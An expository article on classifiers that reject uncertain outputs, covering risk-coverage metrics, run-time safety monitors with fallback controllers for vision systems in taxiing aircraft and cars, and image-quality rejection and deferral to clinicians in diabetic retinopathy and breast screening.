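Suppose a wildlife camera uses a classifier to name the animal in each picture. By day, the system accepts 80% of pictures and misidentifies 1% of those. At night, it accepts 40% and misidentifies 20% of those. The operator calibrates the threshold in summer, when 90% of pictures are taken by day, and the true error rate among accepted pictures is exactly the 2% target. In winter, half the pictures are taken at night.

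| 10,000 pictures | Accepted by day | Accepted at night | Wrong among accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer: 9,000 day, 1,000 night | 7,200 | 400 | 72 + 80 = 152 | 2.0% |
| Winter: 5,000 day, 5,000 night | 4,000 | 2,000 | 40 + 400 = 440 | 7.3% |

The classifier and threshold are the same in both seasons, but the winter error rate is more than three times the target. The operator could notice that coverage has fallen from 76% to 60%, but would have to label some winter pictures to discover the extra errors. Even in summer, when the guarantee holds, one in five accepted night pictures is wrong.

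Ashby and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to calibrate separately for each known group, which leaves fewer examples for each. The other is to weight the calibration examples to match the new inputs. Here, each summer night picture would count as five pictures and each day picture as five-ninths of one. Weighting works if the operator can estimate the new mix and nothing else has changed. If a damaged lens blurred every picture, the summer set would contain no similar pictures to weight more heavily.

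### Scoring a whole rejection curve

An operator needs to know the error rate at one threshold, but researchers comparing methods usually want to consider every threshold. They draw a risk-coverage curve, which shows the selective risk at each level of coverage as the threshold falls. The most common summary is the area under this curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

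In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. At low coverage, the system has accepted few outputs, so one error makes up a large share of them. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead, which gives what safety engineers call residual hazard. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized". The table shows how much a single error adds to each measure for 20 classifier outputs, ranked from most to least confident.

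| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| 10th | 3.8% | 2.75% |
| 20th | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The AUGRC depends only on the classifier's accuracy (a) and the AUROC of its confidence score:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The AUGRC is the share of all inputs that become undetected errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. For an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90, the AUGRC is 1.4%. A perfect ranking would reduce it to 0.5%, and a random one would raise it to 5%. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers the AUGRC.

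The AURC doesn't have this property. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the AURC favoured the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The better method made 446 errors, and a few of the most confident ones accounted for its poor score. The pictures behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC was partly measuring faults in the test set. On five of six image collections, switching to the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods.

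The objection is strong when the goal is to rank methods in general. But confident errors matter a great deal to an operator who plans to accept only the most confident outputs, as Phillips and colleagues found with biomedical questions. The AUGRC gives those errors less weight and also averages over thresholds the operator would never use. Traub and colleagues themselves recommend using the selective risk at a fixed threshold to judge a particular application, and suggest a partial area when some levels of coverage are irrelevant.

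### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal curve

A perfect confidence score would rank every right output above every wrong one. A classifier with 80% accuracy could then answer 80% of inputs without any errors. If it answered 90% of inputs (90% coverage), it would have to accept some wrong outputs, and its accuracy would be 0.80/0.90, or 89%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot measure how far real classifiers fall below this ideal. For example, if this classifier is right on 92% of its answers at 70% coverage, it falls 8 percentage points below the ideal of 100%.

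Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes. Some inputs are ambiguous, so nobody could know in advance which answers will be wrong. The classifier may be too simple for the task, or its confidence score may rank outputs badly. A small labelled sample makes the measured curve imprecise. The fifth cause is imperfect training combined with changes in the inputs. Their formula adds these up to give an upper limit on the gap, so it doesn't show exactly how much each one contributes. In their experiments, larger networks had smaller gaps, and accuracy was lower at every level of coverage on pictures that human labellers disagreed about.

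Calibrating the confidence scores does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes their ranking much. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all logits by a constant, can change the order slightly. Suppose one picture has softmax values of 0.60 and 0.40 for two categories, and another has 0.62 for the best category and 0.01 for each of 38 others. Dividing the logits by 2 changes the top scores to 0.55 and 0.17, which puts the first picture ahead. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three types of network but left their gaps almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gaps most, because it changed which outputs ranked highest.

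Rabanser and Papernot tested one classifier on increasingly corrupted photographs and another, trained to detect cancer, on images from a different hospital. In both cases, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal, because the confidence scores no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones. They recommend that systems whose inputs may change like this also use a method for detecting the change, or a confidence score that stays reliable despite it.

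## Vision systems in cars and aircraft: a separate monitor with a fallback

A car or an aircraft keeps moving after a monitor rejects the output of its vision system, so engineers have to decide in advance what will control it next. A common solution is to pair the neural network with a separate monitor and a simpler controller that they trust. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture.

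### The Simplex architecture

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex system. The high-performance controller does the job well but has no guarantee of safety. The safe controller is simple, and typically stops the vehicle or performs basic manoeuvres with classical control methods. The monitor switches control between the two. Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that when the high-performance controller is a neural network, the design separates capability from authority. The network proposes actions, but they affect the vehicle only while the monitor keeps the network in control.

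One reason for this design is certification. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that nobody can trace a neural network's code back to its requirements, because its behaviour comes from training. But if the monitor and the safe controller keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, developers can concentrate on verifying those two parts.

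A separate monitor is also easier to change than one trained into the network, as SelectiveNet's is. Changing a built-in monitor means retraining the whole model, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second, pointing 10 degrees away from the centre line, and the safe controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways while stopping. If it must stay within 6 metres of the centre line, the monitor has to switch before the aircraft is 3.8 metres from the line.

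In the traditional design, once the safe controller takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the network, and retrained the network during operation to make it safer. The traditional design also requires engineers to prove in advance that the safe controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation. The paper proved that the whole system prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes output unsafe commands.

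### A network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Several research groups have tested run-time assurance on a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version for an unmanned aircraft, with a camera on the wing that points towards the nose. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. It estimates from each picture the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line (the cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the line (the heading error). A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated an experimental machine-learning taxi system on a real Cessna Caravan.

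*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) used a flight simulator to find out when such a network fails. A run counted as successful if the cross-track error stayed below 40 feet. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Early morning pictures were darker than those in the training set, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in view. The researchers also put a black square on the picture to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square did no harm in many positions, but it could make the system fail when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

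He and colleagues built these findings into a monitor. A conventional image-processing program finds blocked areas of the picture, and the monitor weights each one by the risk at that position. It raises an alarm if the total stays too high for long enough. Reacting to every spot above a certain size would have caused many false alarms. Other rules cover the network's outputs and the aircraft's motion. For example, the speed must stay below 5 metres per second, and the estimated heading error must not exceed 10 degrees for two seconds or more. When the aircraft breaks a rule, the system can switch to estimating its position from its speed and direction, or stop and contact a remote operator. He and colleagues describe this switch but report no tests of it.

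Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built a demonstration in which three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network. The preferred monitor calculates it from GPS velocity. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, a conventional vision program looks for the painted line, and if that fails too, the third monitor uses acceleration. The system predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary halts. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera picture resembles the training data, which helps the system recover after slowing down or halting.

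To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning pictures and ran it at 4 p.m. They trained another only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no figures for how often the monitors would miss a failure or stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested a monitor on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centre line. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers made the camera images harder to read, for example with night-time darkness, and used 100 runs to calibrate the monitor and 900 to test it. The rate of false triggers was close to zero, and over 80% of the runs that the monitor interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure. The other stops, fewer than a fifth, were unnecessary in hindsight,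 probably because a bad position estimate does not always take the aircraft off the runway.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a gentler fallback. The aircraft slows a little each time the monitor rejects a picture, and the network resumes control when an acceptable picture arrives. If the rejections continue, the aircraft eventually stops. In two example runs, this kept the aircraft on the runway when the network alone would have steered it off. The extra computation reduced the system's speed from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

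Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS provides an independent position, and the monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is getting too close to the edge. Detecting pedestrians from a car is harder. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a laser sensor can detect an obstacle but can't reliably tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. The car depends on its vision network for that, so the monitor has to assess the network itself.

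### Enclosing normal activity in boxes

One way to judge a network is to check whether its internal activity looks normal. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, do this for image classifiers. They build the monitor as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, record the value of every neuron in a hidden layer near the output.
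3. Within each class, group images with similar values into clusters.
4. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box that contains it. The box runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each neuron.

For a new image, the monitor checks only the boxes for the class the network predicts. If the image's values fall inside one of them, the system outputs the prediction. Otherwise, it returns "do not know".

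Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron layer and two classes, which could be "stop sign" and "speed limit". Four training images of stop signs give the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the stop-sign box covers 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Five speed-limit images give a box that covers 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The table shows what the monitor would do with four new images.

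| Predicted class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.45 | 0.50 | Accept: inside the stop-sign box |
| Stop sign | 0.45 | 0.60 | Reject: neuron 2 is too high |
| Stop sign | 0.02 | 0.30 | Reject: inside the box for the other class |
| Speed limit | 0.03 | 0.35 | Accept: inside the speed-limit box |

An advertisement that happened to produce the values in the first row would also pass as a stop sign. The monitor cannot detect an unfamiliar image whose values fall inside the right box.

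Clustering reduces this problem by removing empty space from the boxes. Suppose some stop signs photographed at night gave values near (0.90, 0.90). A single box around all the stop signs would also contain (0.60, 0.70), which is far from every training image. Separate boxes for day and night would exclude it. The method adds clusters until another one would bring little improvement.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on four image collections, including one of German traffic signs. For each collection, they trained networks on some of the classes and then ran them on images from all the classes. A softmax threshold performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because the network often assigned very high confidence to images from unfamiliar classes. The box monitor did not depend on that confidence, and it took less than a millisecond per image on a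 laptop.

Boxes based on too few images are too small and cause false alarms. The traffic-sign collection had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so the researchers enlarged its boxes by 10%. In a test with handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to eliminate false alarms. In the two-neuron example, this would extend the stop-sign range for the first neuron to about 0.29–0.53. Larger boxes also let more unfamiliar images through.

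### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Henzinger and colleagues designed their monitor to detect classes that the network had never seen. In 2023, Joris Guérin and colleagues argued that safety monitors should instead be judged by how well they detect wrong outputs. An unusual input can still lead to a correct output, as happened with the foggy runway pictures. Ferreira and colleagues add in their survey that ordinary inputs are not always safe and that the border between ordinary and unusual inputs is unclear. The taxiing network can illustrate all four combinations of ordinary or unusual input and correct or wrong output.

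| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | On a clear morning, the network estimates the aircraft's position accurately | On a clear morning, the estimate is several metres off |
| Unusual picture | Dirt covers a part of the lens that doesn't matter, and the estimate is accurate | The aircraft's afternoon shadow is in view, and the estimate is several metres off |

A monitor that detects only unusual pictures would miss the error on the clear morning and raise a false alarm about the harmless dirt. Suppose a network gets 45 of 900 ordinary pictures wrong and 60 of 100 unusual ones wrong. A perfect detector of unusual pictures would reject all 100 unusual ones. It would catch 60 of the 105 errors, miss the other 45 and reject 40 correct outputs.

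When an image belongs to a class that the network doesn't know, any output will be wrong, so detecting the unusual input also detects the error. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs. The distinction between unusual inputs and errors matters most for fog, darkness and dirt, which a network may or may not handle correctly. Even then, a cautious engineer might reject all unusual inputs, because tests on ordinary pictures give little evidence of how often the network gets unusual ones right. That is a reasonable choice if rejections cause little disruption.

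Monitors can also use a network's past mistakes. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) draws a second set of boxes around the values recorded when the network was wrong. The monitor accepts an output if its values fall only in a box for correct outputs, marks it as uncertain if they also fall in a box for wrong outputs, and rejects it otherwise.

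SENA (similarity-based error-checking of neural activations), which Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues published in 2023, follows the same principle. It records a network's activations for training images that the network classified correctly and for ones that it got wrong. It then compares the network's activations for each new image with these records to judge whether the output is reliable. SENA can therefore reject an ordinary-looking image if the network's activations resemble those from past mistakes.

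### Setting a threshold for unknown threats

The previous section's methods for choosing a threshold assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set, but a safety monitor also has to handle conditions that nobody anticipated. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a threshold works under such conditions.

They used three collections of small images, two networks for each and four types of monitor, including the box monitor, which gave 24 combinations. They tested each one against nine threats. Three were sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three were changes in image quality (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image deliberately to cause an error. For each of the 216 resulting cases, they chose the threshold using four different sets of images:

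- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

They also needed a measure of what makes a good threshold. Their first choice, the F1 score, combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are real errors. In 116 of 864 trials, it led to a threshold that rejected every test image. The researchers therefore balanced the numbers of right and wrong outputs before calculating F1, and also tried a second measure, the g-mean:

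g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of right outputs accepted).

A monitor that catches 90% of errors and accepts 70% of right outputs has a g-mean of 0.79. One that rejects everything scores zero.

Thresholds worked best when the researchers had examples of the threat in advance. Without such examples, it was best to use only ordinary images and maximize the g-mean. Adding the eight other threats did not help, and in the case shown in the table it made the results worse. In that case, the network classified small photographs under an adversarial attack, and the monitor measured how far the network's activations were from those typical of each class.

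| Images used to set the threshold | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 90.9% | 31.9% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary and this attack | 87.9% | 28.7% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary and eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% | 56.8% |

The monitor's AUROC was 0.848 in every row, since only the threshold changed. Dang and colleagues think the other threats were too varied. Some looked very different from the training images but caused no errors, while others caused errors despite being almost invisible. Mixing them spread out the scores of both right and wrong outputs, which moved the threshold away from the best value for this attack.

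Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of correct outputs. This threshold gave lower F1 scores and g-means than one optimized for the g-mean. Examples of a threat are worth adding only if a safety analysis shows that the system is likely to face it. Published results that rely on the AUROC, or on thresholds tuned to the test threat, probably overstate how well a monitor will handle unexpected threats.

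### Combining several measures in SPROUT

Since different scores miss different errors, a monitor can combine several. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a monitor that uses up to nine types of uncertainty measure. Some use the monitored classifier's probabilities, and others check whether different classifiers agree with it or whether it gives similar inputs the same label. One measures how well another network can reconstruct the input, which is harder for unfamiliar inputs. A final classifier, trained on examples of right and wrong outputs from other datasets, uses these measures to decide whether to reject the output. SPROUT doesn't need access to the monitored classifier's internal activity.

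The researchers tested SPROUT with more than 20 classifiers on tables of data and on images. It worked best with a simple classifier that detected attacks in network traffic and was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the outputs, including every error and almost no correct outputs. On photographs of food, it reduced the errors of the image network AlexNet from 16.7% to 3.3% of all inputs. It removed only a small share of the errors on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. None of the image collections consisted of driving scenes.

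Agreement with five other networks was by far the most influential measure for images. The measure works only if those networks don't make the same mistakes as the base model, and running them takes time. SPROUT made image classification about five times slower. Khokhar and colleagues suggest using only the faster measures when time is short, though this may catch fewer errors.

### Rejecting doubtful safety forecasts

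A Simplex monitor may also need to forecast whether the vehicle could reach an unsafe state within a set time. An exact calculation is usually too slow to run while the vehicle is moving. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to approximate this calculation from a system's current state, such as its positions and speeds. The most dangerous error is to predict that the system will stay safe when it could become unsafe.

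The forecasting network therefore has its own monitor, which uses conformal prediction to calculate two numbers for each forecast. Confidence measures how strongly the evidence favours the forecast over the alternative, and credibility measures how well the state matches the training data. A second classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of the two tend to accompany errors. When the monitor rejects a forecast, the system could switch to a safe mode or run the slow exact calculation.

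Bortolussi and colleagues tested this on simulations of six systems, including a helicopter and a car's cruise control. On average, 99.7% of the forecasts were right. The monitor caught 99.5% of the errors and rejected about 5% of all forecasts. For the cruise control, the network made 12 errors in 10,000 forecasts, and the monitor rejected all 12 along with about 350 correct forecasts. The researchers then retrained the network and the monitor with more examples of the kinds of state the monitor had rejected. This lowered the rejection rates, which had ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% across the six systems, to between 0.5% and 4.5%. The monitor still caught every error in five of the systems and 94% of the errors for the helicopter.

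### False alarms in a moving vehicle

Even a low false alarm rate is a problem for a monitor that checks many pictures a second. At 25 pictures a second, a rate of 1% produces a false alarm every four seconds on average. In a traditional Simplex system, the first false alarm would put the safe controller in charge for the rest of the journey.

The system could instead switch to the fallback only after several rejections in a row. Three consecutive false alarms would occur only about once every 11 hours if false alarms were independent, but consecutive pictures are similar, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. Waiting also delays the response to real errors. In the two seconds that He and colleagues allow for a large heading error, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course at 5 metres per second would drift 1.7 metres sideways.

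A monitor could also account for whether an error would matter. Ferreira and colleagues cite research showing that a car's failure to detect an obstacle is dangerous only at certain speeds and distances, so a monitor could be strict in those situations and more lenient elsewhere. The researchers consider this approach promising but note that nobody has yet explored it for monitors of machine-learning models.

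How serious a false alarm is depends on the fallback. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can occasionally reject its reading of a traffic light, as long as it recognizes the light in time to brake. A rejected output from a pedestrian detector is more likely to trigger emergency braking, which can cause a collision if another car is close behind. Cofer's requirements for a taxiing aircraft include avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway as well as staying on it. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback must keep it flying.

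## Medical screening: rejected images and cases passed to doctors

When a monitor in a medical screening programme rejects an image, the programme usually takes another photograph, books a second appointment or has a doctor read the image. This means more time and travel for patients, and those who miss the second appointment may go without treatment. A well-studied example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina at the back of the eye. Early detection prevents much of the sight loss, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended.

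### Picture quality in IDx-DR

IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them, so a clinic with no eye specialist can use it. In April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its two parts, an image quality algorithm and a diagnostic algorithm.

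The image quality algorithm is the monitor, and it checks that the pictures cover the right area of the retina with good enough focus, colour balance and exposure. It runs before the diagnosis and uses only the pictures, so it can't catch a wrong diagnosis of a clear picture. The diagnostic algorithm is the base model. Its detectors find signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a classifier combines their findings. If the algorithm detects "more than mild" disease, the patient is referred to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient is tested again at a later date.

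An examination runs as follows:

1. The operator takes two pictures of each eye and submits all four.
2. If the quality is insufficient, the software indicates whether the problem is the area covered or the image itself, and the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
3. If the third attempt fails, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops, which can take half an hour, and makes up to three more attempts.
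4. If those fail too, the final output is "insufficient quality".

The trial, which the manufacturer funded, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients with a different camera. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote, without knowing what IDx-DR had found.

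IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). The targets were 85% and 82.5%. It gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the Wisconsin readers had graded. This share, which Abràmoff and colleagues call imageability, is the system's coverage.

Repeated attempts made that coverage possible. Only 64.7% of patients got through on the first attempt, and 23.6% needed the eye drops. Patients with cataracts needed more attempts. Most patients whose first pictures the monitor rejected eventually got a result. A bank can't fix a badly written cheque by scanning it again, because the handwriting would be the same.

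### Counting patients who get no result

IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients whom the Wisconsin readers had graded. The published sensitivity and specificity exclude these 33. The readers had better images, so they could tell that 10 of the 33 had the disease.

| | Detected | Not detected | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 173 | 25 | 10 | 208 |
| No disease | 65 | 556 | 23 | 644 |
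| Total | 238 | 581 | 33 | 852 |

The accuracy figures depend on how an evaluator counts the 33. (The first row below differs slightly from the trial's main figures, which come from a statistical model.)

| Patients with no result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as referred | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Counted as cleared | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
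| Counted as failures | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which tells clinics to retest or refer patients immediately if IDx-DR gives no result, and warns that these patients may have disease that threatens their sight. In the trial, about 30% of patients with no result had the disease, compared with 4.3% of those IDx-DR cleared. The group with no result was only 33 patients, though the summary counts 38 at one point, which would make the share 26%. On either count, a clinic would be making a serious mistake if it took "no result" to mean that a patient was free of the disease.

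Counting these patients as referred assumes that they all see a specialist and that the specialist finds the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The trial also left out 40 patients for whom the Wisconsin readers had no complete grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

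Because so few patients lacked a result, the choice of method changes the figures by only a few percentage points. The difference would be larger if a system gave no result for a fifth of patients, both with and without the disease. Of 200 patients with the disease, 40 would get no result, and at the same sensitivity the system would detect about 140 of the other 160. The published sensitivity would still be 87.4%, but only 70% of the patients with the disease would have received a correct result.

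MDedge reports on a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. The follow-up rate was 58% in primary care and 80% in specialist clinics.

### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results can take up to ten weeks. Google Health had developed a system that was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to study how the system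 worked in practice.

Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that a blur or dark area could hide a part of the eye that the system needed for a definite result.

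Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet connections added to the delays. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

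Google's rejection rate of over 20% and IDx-DR's 4% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of images and the second is a share of patients after up to six attempts. IDx-DR's rejection rate on the first attempt was higher than 20%. The US trial's procedure allowed time for retakes and eye drops after a rejection, while a busy Thai clinic had much less time for each patient.

The nurses were probably right about many of the patients, since most people who attend screening don't have serious eye disease, but a nurse can't confirm that from a picture in which part of the retina is hidden. There is some evidence that an algorithm can judge picture quality well. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* examined a sample of Thai images for which an algorithm and the regional graders disagreed about whether the image was gradable. Adjudicators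 sided with the algorithm 70.9% of the time. This figure covers disagreements in both directions, so it may include images that the algorithm accepted and the grader rejected.

Human readers also apply different standards when deciding whether an image can be graded. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that the share of images called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27% across readers in one urban screening programme.

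In response, Beede's team had eye specialists review each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records, instead of having the clinic refer the patient automatically. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it took up specialists' time, and the system was being tried because specialists were scarce. The team also began holding workshops with nurses and specialists to plan how future clinics would use the system.

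*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it is unclear how many were due to rejected images alone.

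### CoDoC and learning to defer

In learning to defer, a system uses past cases to estimate when a person is likely to do better than the base model. An image quality check, by contrast, rejects a case without considering how well a doctor would handle it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, presents a medical example of learning to defer called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow).

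CoDoC learns from past cases for which three things are known: the AI model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. The score, s, runs from 0 (confident that there is no disease) to 1 (confident that there is). From these cases, CoDoC learns how the accuracy of the AI and of the clinicians varies with the score. In simplified form, it then defers a new case to a clinician if

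P(clinician is right | s) > P(AI is right | s).

CoDoC either defers a case to a clinician or uses the AI's answer. A clinic can set it to give missed disease more weight than false alarms. For a new case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, so clinicians have to read only the cases it defers. It doesn't need access to the AI model's inner workings, and Dvijotham told Analytics India Magazine that it can work with a variety of proprietary systems.

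A plain confidence threshold uses only the right-hand side of this inequality. Suppose a clinic defers every case in which the AI is less than 90% likely to be right. The table compares this threshold with learned deferral, using invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| AI score | Cases | AI right | Clinician right | Plain threshold | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 700 | 99% | 97% | AI | AI |
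| 0.1–0.4 | 100 | 85% | 80% | Clinician | AI |
| 0.4–0.7 | 100 | 65% | 85% | Clinician | Clinician |
| 0.7–1 | 100 | 92% | 96% | AI | Clinician |

The AI alone would make 65 errors and the clinicians alone 60. The plain threshold would lower the total to 50 and learned deferral to 41, with clinicians reading 200 images in both cases. The threshold sends clinicians the second group, on which they make more errors than the AI, and leaves the last group to the AI, although clinicians are better at it. In terms of Chow's rule for cheque readers, the penalty for a rejection now varies from case to case because it includes the clinician's own errors.

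Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on records from a British breast screening programme in which two readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and a further review settles disagreements. Compared with this procedure, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' reading by about two-thirds. The researchers also combined CoDoC with five commercial AI systems for tuberculosis screening. With three of them, it produced 5–15% fewer false positives than the AI or clinicians alone, at the same rate of missed cases.

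These results come from historical data, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical. Clinicians might perform differently if they saw only the deferred cases. A hospital would need to refit CoDoC if its clinicians had different strengths from those in the training records. Because CoDoC relies on the AI's score, it could accept a confident answer based on a blurred picture, so it doesn't replace a quality check.

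Other studies also favour methods that take the human into account. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* compared learning to defer with a plain uncertainty threshold on the task of identifying patients with other illnesses from medical records. The diagnostic network alone had an F1 score of 0.70, and the plain threshold helped only slightly. Learning to defer raised the score to 0.82 on the cases the network kept, but passed 54% of patients to a person. A version that also used the network's uncertainty reached the same score while deferring 49%.

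*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applied a similar idea to scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI model was better at detecting early scarring. The system divided cases between them, which reduced the number needing a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%.

### Wider use in clinics

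IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, has moved from trials into routine use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using it and notes that the manufacturer, not the clinician, accepts liability under its contracts. Coverage can be higher than in the 2017 trial. Innolitics' summary of a later FDA filing for an eye-screening device reports imageability of 99.1%, whether the operator took one picture of each eye or two.

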